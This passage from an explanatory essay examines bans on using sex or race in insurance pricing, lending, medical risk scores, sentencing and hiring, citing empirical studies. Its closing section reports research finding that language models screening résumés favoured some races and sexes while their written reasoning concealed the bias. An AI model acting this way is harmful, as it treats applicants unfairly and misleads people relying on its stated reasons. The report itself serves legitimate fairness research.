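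The annuities in the model differ a lot from the ones British insurers sold. Most of those paid a level sum, and a few paid more each year. Real insurers may therefore have had less scope to undo the transfer to women. The estimates for women are also less precise, because only 1,216 of the customers were women.

Finkelstein and colleagues warn against applying the low efficiency cost to voluntary markets, because their model doesn't let people decline to buy an annuity, the response that would do the most damage. Since 2015, British retirees have generally been free to take their pension savings without buying one. A man who thinks the common price is bad value can now keep his money invested, and the women who still want an annuity would then have fewer men to share the cost with.

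### German men and private health insurance

The best measurement of how people responded to the EU's ban comes from German health insurance, where customers had an alternative to private cover. Most Germans belong to the statutory system, which bases contributions on income and has never charged women more. About one in ten has private insurance, which sets premiums by individual risk. Self-employed people, civil servants, high earners and some low-paid part-time workers ("mini-jobbers") may opt for private cover, but returning to the statutory system is hard. Until December 2012, private insurers could charge women more because women use more health care.

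Huang and Salm (2020), in *The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection*, used a yearly survey of German households from 2004 to 2015. Their main sample had 96,594 yearly observations of people aged 26 to 54 in the statutory system. They compared how often women and men left it for private insurance, before and after the ban:

effect of the ban = change in women's switching rate − change in men's switching rate

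Before the ban, women were 0.7 percentage points less likely than similar men to switch in a given year. The ban narrowed that gap by 0.4 points. This is a large change relative to the switching rates, which averaged about 1.2 percent a year for men and 0.6 percent for women.

The gap between men's and women's switching rates narrowed because men became less likely to switch to private insurance, while women's switching stayed flat or fell slightly. Private premiums had risen sharply for men but had not fallen for women. The ban therefore discouraged men from joining, as adverse selection predicts for the group whose price rises.

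| Group | Gap between men and women before the ban | Reduction after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed people | 3.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Mini-jobbers | 1.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Employees | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Civil servants | Not significant | Not significant |

Civil servants receive large subsidies for private insurance, so a change in premiums gave them little reason to reconsider. The ban had no significant effect on how many people returned to the statutory system, probably because the rules rarely allow it.

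The pattern across jobs supports the explanation, but the gap between men and women also narrowed by about 0.5 points in 2010, before the European court had ruled, and then widened again. That estimate is imprecise, but it shows that other causes could move the gap by as much as the measured effect. The full sample contains only 820 switches to private insurance in eleven years. Huang and Salm also found no significant change in doctor visits, so they infer that private insurers' customers became more expensive because women cost more on average.

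If the estimate is right, the ban hardly affected whether Germans had health insurance. Some men who were cheap to insure and would have gone private stayed in the statutory system, where their contributions help pay for people who cost more. Someone who thinks private insurers had been taking too many of the healthiest people could see this as an advantage of the ban.

### Which markets a ban harms most

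A ban does the most harm when low-risk people face a large price rise and can easily leave. The rise depends on how much the two groups' risks differ and how many people are in each. If half of the 1,000 people in the invented market had a 4 percent chance of a loss, a common price would start at 250 instead of 160, and many more low-risk people would probably refuse to pay it.

People can drop insurance more easily when they have an alternative. German men had the statutory system and many retirees have savings, but a young woman who needs to drive to work has no legal substitute for car insurance. Insurers can also keep low-risk customers by using other predictors that are still allowed, such as distance driven. A ban on pricing by sex in car insurance should therefore mostly move money between people, while the same ban on voluntary life insurance or annuities is more likely to leave some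 people without cover.

Genetic tests in life insurance combine several of the dangers. Cover is often voluntary, the difference in risk can be very large, and customers may know a result that the insurer can't see. But few people carry the most dangerous genes, which limits the effect on prices. Suppose 1 customer in 1,000 has a gene that makes her ten times as likely to die during the policy. If she buys the same amount of cover as everyone else, the price for all of them rises by only 0.9 percent. If she buys ten times as much, it rises by 8.9 percent. Australia's voluntary moratorium guarded against this by letting life insurers ask for test results on large policies. The 2026 ban removed that protection, so its effect on prices will depend largely on how many people with bad results buy unusually large policies.

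## Whether the insurance reasoning holds in lending, medicine, sentencing and hiring

When an insurer ignores sex, some customers pay more and others pay less, but the premiums can still cover the claims. Lenders, doctors, judges and employers also make predictions about people, but when they ignore a feature, the harm to some people doesn't always bring a matching benefit to others. For example, if a doctor ignores a fact that would have revealed one patient's illness, no other patient becomes healthier as a result.

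### Lending

Lenders pool costs much as insurers do. If a lender makes one-year loans of 1,000 to 100 people and 10 of them repay nothing, it must charge the other 90 interest of 11.1 percent to recover its money. Suppose the default rate is 5 percent in one half of the borrowers and 15 percent in the other. Separate interest rates would then be 5.3 and 17.6 percent. With a common rate, the safer half pays for some of the riskier half's defaults.

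Errors in lending can do more damage than errors in an insurance price. Lenders refuse many applicants outright, so someone whose risk they overestimate may not get a loan. A high interest rate also makes a loan harder to repay, so it can help cause the default the lender predicted. Underestimating risk can also hurt borrowers, because those who can't repay still owe the debt.

An audit published in December 2025 shows how such errors can differ by race and sex. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. The platform approves and prices loans automatically, without using race or sex. It gave the researchers every variable in its risk model, which outside auditors rarely get. To allow auditing, the platform inferred race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names.

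The researchers then compared profits. If a lender prices each loan according to its risk, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. A group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much for its risk.

| Borrowers | Yearly return to the lender |
|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3–8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

By this test, the platform charged women too much and Black borrowers too little. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but that can't explain the gaps, because its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. The gaps also remained when the researchers estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the first offer.

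The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same variables. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's own score probably had the same errors, since at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers and women defaulted less often than men.

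Adding race and sex to the substitute corrected both errors, though it barely helped the model tell individual borrowers apart. The chance that it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer rose only from 66.5 to 66.7 percent, well within the margin of error. The simulated effects on whole groups were larger:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
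| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| Other racial groups | +1 point | Almost none |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | Almost none |

Applying the same argument from accuracy would therefore help women and harm Black applicants. Someone who thinks lenders should not compound past injustice has a reason to keep race out of the model, but much less reason to keep sex out. American lending law forbids using either. Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) describes the administration as trying to dismantle fair-lending regulation, but the ban has so far survived.

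The audit covers one platform, and a test based on profits can't show whether the lender wrongly refused people. The audit's figures for race also depend on inferred labels, which exaggerated a racial gap in the North Carolina voter data.

European data support the finding about women. *Gender as a Risk Factor* (2025) analyses 9,707 loans from a Lithuanian platform that does not use sex to set interest rates. Men had 37 percent higher odds of default than women with the same credit rating, age, education and loan size, but paid about the same interest. If 6 percent of women with a given profile default, about 8 percent of men with that profile would.

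In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) studied loan approvals rather than loan pricing. They used data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender, to simulate three kinds of law. The first lets lenders collect and use applicants' sex, the second lets them collect it but not use it to decide on applicants, and the third bans both. One of the researchers reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* that leaving sex out raised their measure of discrimination by a factor of nearly 2.8 and cut profits by about 0.25 percent.

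The account explains this with a simplified example in which a woman with three years of work experience is as likely to repay as a man with five. If most past borrowers were men, a model that isn't given applicants' sex learns a standard that suits men and refuses everyone with three years. Adding women to the training data, or removing men, can lower the standard to three years, which helps the women but also lets in men who are bad risks. The researchers also predicted each applicant's sex from other facts, with up to 91 percent accuracy. Using the prediction removed almost 70 percent of the discrimination, but a lender that did this would be evading the ban.

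Their measure of discrimination compares how often approved men and approved women repay. Coots and colleagues explain that a gap can appear even when a lender treats everyone alike. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's risk of default exactly and approves everyone below 10 percent. If the approved women average 4 percent and the approved men 7 percent, the women will repay more often even though both sexes faced the same limit. The factor of 2.8 is therefore weaker evidence of unfairness than it seems.

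Removing sex can also work as intended. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, tested several models on data from retail borrowers. The models failed the fairness tests when they used sex. Most passed when they did not, though some highly non-linear ones still failed. The result also depended heavily on the developer's training settings. A lender can't know whether a ban will help or harm women without testing its own model.

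### Why a patient may want the feature used

A medical risk estimate usually affects only the patient it describes. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) used survey data on about 18,000 American adults. Diabetes screening is generally worthwhile when a person's risk is above about 1.5 percent. Among Asian Americans with an estimated risk of 1 percent based on age and body mass index, about 2 percent had diabetes. A doctor relying on that estimate would not offer them a test they should have.

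The researchers valued detecting a case at 70 times the cost of a test, so

expected gain from screening = 70 × risk − 1,

measured in tests. If a test costs $100 in money and time, screening someone with a 2 percent risk brings an expected net gain of $40. The patient loses that gain if the doctor ignores her race, and nobody else receives it. She could therefore consistently want her doctor to use her race and her insurer to ignore it. In insurance, ignoring a feature can lower her premium at other people's expense, but in screening it only leaves the doctor knowing less about her.

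Charles Manski makes a general version of this case in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). He argues that, from the patient's point of view, race is one more fact that may predict disease, and doctors can use it without knowing why it does. Leaving it out, in his view, harms patients whenever it would have changed the best decision.

The gains are often small, though. In the diabetes study, 84 percent of Asian Americans and at least 93 percent of every other group would get the same recommendation whether or not the prediction used race. Most people whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where the benefit of a test roughly equals its cost. Using race was worth an average of about $8 per person for Asian Americans, less than $2 for white Americans, and almost nothing for Black and Hispanic Americans. Coots and colleagues concluded that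 a serious drawback, such as lower trust in doctors, could outweigh these benefits.

Using race to predict risk matters more when treatment is scarce. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 95 percent of people would get the same recommendation with or without the use of race for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. But if only the riskiest quarter of people could have statins, which lower the risk of heart disease, using race would raise the benefit to Black patients by about 15 percent. Rationing also makes medicine more like insurance, because giving treatment to one patient then means denying it to another.

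### Race in the kidney equation

Laboratories use creatinine, a waste product in the blood, together with age and sex to estimate how much blood a patient's kidneys filter. The standard American equation of 2009 also used race. In the studies behind it, Black participants had more creatinine on average than others with the same kidney function, so the equation gave Black patients an estimate about 16 percent higher than other patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex.

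Critics objected that race is a social category and that the adjustment could delay Black patients' care. Some hospitals dropped the race term and left the rest of the equation alone, which amounts to treating everyone as non-Black. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, instead refitted the equation without race. They tested all three versions on 4,050 people whose kidney function doctors had measured directly:

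| Equation | Typical error for Black patients | Typical error for others |
|---|---|---|
| With race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Race term dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Refitted without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The figures are in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size, and an estimate below 60 usually indicates kidney disease. The old equation made Black patients look about 3 units healthier than equally ill patients of other races, while the new one, which omits race, makes them look almost 8 units sicker.

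A national task force nevertheless recommended the 2021 equation for every American laboratory, as described in *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. The switch moved more than 5 million adults to a different stage of kidney function, according to *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications*. The share of Black adults with an estimate below 60 rose from 7.1 to 9.9 percent, while the share of other adults fell from 7.5 to 5.9 percent. Black patients may now get treatment earlier, but some will receive a diagnosis they don't need or lose access to drugs that are unsafe for weak kidneys. Other patients now risk missing a diagnosis they need or receiving drugs that are unsafe for them.

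The equation also helps ration donated kidneys. American patients with advanced disease can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20, so an estimate that was too high could keep a Black patient off the list. From January 5, 2023, transplant programmes had to identify such patients and apply to restore their lost time (UNOS, *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, 2023). The American Kidney Fund reports that more than 21,000 people gained time, just over a year and a half on average. A study linked the change to about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black patients.

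Restoring waiting time to Black kidney patients depended on old laboratory results. At one transplant centre, 109 of 274 eligible patients gained time, but 104 lacked the necessary results, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Restoring time also moved other patients back on the waiting list, since the supply of kidneys did not increase. The case for it is that the old equation had taken that time from Black patients.

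*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* cites a Paris study in which the original equation was almost exactly right for Black patients, while the new one was about 5 units too low. However, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found that in England, removing the adjustment for Black patients from the older equations did not significantly reduce their accuracy. The category "Black" may predict different things in different countries, which is a practical reason to leave it out of an equation that laboratories use worldwide.

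Race is also hard to record consistently. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an internist describes a heart-disease calculator with the question "Black, White, or other?", which doctors had to answer by guessing or asking the patient. Some patients find the use of race offensive. Supporters of race-based estimates reply that this is no reason to give everyone a worse prediction. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities.

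For kidneys, a second blood test avoids much of the dilemma. In Inker and colleagues' study, equations that combine creatinine with cystatin C, a protein in the blood, were more accurate and differed less between racial groups. The English study found no evidence that the accuracy of these equations varied by ethnicity. Measuring cystatin C reduces the need to use race, just as measuring distance driven reduced the need to use sex in the Spanish car-insurance data. However, the cystatin C test costs more, and fewer laboratories offer it.

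### Sentencing

Sentencing has no equivalent of an insurance pool. If a risk score overestimates a woman's chance of reoffending, she may spend longer in prison, and nobody else's sentence has to be shorter to balance it. Accurate scores benefit the public as well as defendants, because an underestimate can lead to the early release of someone who goes on to harm others.

Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex tends to overestimate their risk. Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp found this in 2016 in a score that federal probation officers use. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel found the same pattern in the Broward County data on COMPAS. Among defendants with a score of 7 out of 10, more than 60 percent of the men reoffended, compared with fewer than half of the women.

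Ignoring a predictive feature causes a larger error per person in the smaller group. Suppose 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women with a certain record reoffend, and four in five defendants with that record are men. A score that ignores sex gives them all a 57 percent risk, which is 3 points below the rate for men and 12 points above the rate for women.

Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The risk-assessment tool COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the score violated due process because its formula was secret, it relied on group data, and it took his sex into account.

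The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that a score that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, so including sex served accuracy rather than a discriminatory purpose. It also found that Loomis had failed to show that the judge relied on his sex. But the court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings about the score's limits.

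The argument from accuracy would also justify using race if race improved the prediction, a weakness it shares with Arizona's defence of its pension tables in *Norris*. Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection, the constitutional rule that most directly limits unequal treatment by the state, so the court did not decide that question. Sonja Starr, a law professor, argued in 2014 that using sex and poverty in sentencing scores is unconstitutional and punishes people for who they are.

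Starr's objection is strongest when a score lengthens a sentence. Punishment is supposed to depend on what defendants did, not on their sex. A longer sentence also does more harm than a higher car insurance premium, because it takes away a man's liberty rather than his money. The objection is weaker when a court uses the score only to release people or to choose a rehabilitation programme. If a score used for release ignored sex, some women would stay in custody even though they are no more dangerous than the men being released.

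### Hiring

An employer with one vacancy can't split it among the applicants. Better predictions help the employer and the person who gets the job, while each mistake hurts someone who would have done the job better. Hiding information can also lead employers to guess, as happened under "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. The laws were meant to help people with records, who are disproportionately Black men.

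In a 2018 study, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested how laws that bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications affect callbacks for Black and white applicants. They sent about 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. The applicants were young men with names that suggested they were Black or white, and some had a criminal conviction. Employers that asked about records called back applicants without a conviction 63 percent more often than those with one. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws took effect and 43 percent more afterwards.

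This was proxy leakage in reverse, because employers used race, a protected feature, as a stand-in for the criminal record that the law had hidden. Black men without a record were among those hurt most, since the form no longer let them show that they had none. Agan and Starr also found that employers appeared to exaggerate the real racial difference in conviction rates, so these guesses don't count as accurate statistical discrimination.

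It is less clear whether the laws reduced employment. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen estimated in 2020 that they lowered the employment rate of young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. When Anne Burton and David Wasser later corrected errors in the study's list of laws, the result held in the original survey, but a much larger survey showed no significant effect. The experiment remains good evidence about callbacks, which are only the first step towards a job.

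Software could in principle prevent such guesses by hiding race and sex from whoever decides, but whether this works depends on what other data the software uses. INSEAD Knowledge reports that Amazon removed names and gender from the data for an experimental hiring model, but the model still disadvantaged women because it had learned from the company's existing employees, who were mostly men. Amazon discovered the problem before using the model on real applicants.

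### Language models that read free text

A regression uses only the columns its developer supplies, but a language model can read a whole résumé or cover letter. Deleting the column for sex or race still leaves the language model with the applicant's name, clubs, college and way of writing.

Language models can treat people differently because of their wording alone. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models short texts in African American English and standard American English, without stating anyone's race. In hypothetical criminal trials, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of the speakers of standard American English.

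In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested language models on hiring decisions. They gave the models résumés with names that suggested different races and sexes, and asked whether to interview each candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer systems have since replaced. Earlier tests had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate would remove the bias. That instruction stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups.

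The differences favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, so a developer who checked only for the traditional prejudices would have missed them. They also appeared when a candidate's college suggested their race. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' internal calculations. They found the patterns of activity that correlate with race and sex, and set them to a neutral value for every candidate. This cut the differences to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1. Like the discrimination-free price, this method gives everyone the same value for the protected feature, but it doesn't require the employer to record anyone's race.

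The usual defence of statistical discrimination doesn't apply to these models. An insurer can use claims data to justify a surcharge on men, but the models in this experiment had no data on how the employer's past hires had performed, so nothing showed that a candidate's race or sex predicted success in the job. An employer can check whether a model responds to race or sex by submitting the same résumé under different names. Testing other clues to race, such as a college or a club, takes more judgement because they may also reflect a candidate's skills.
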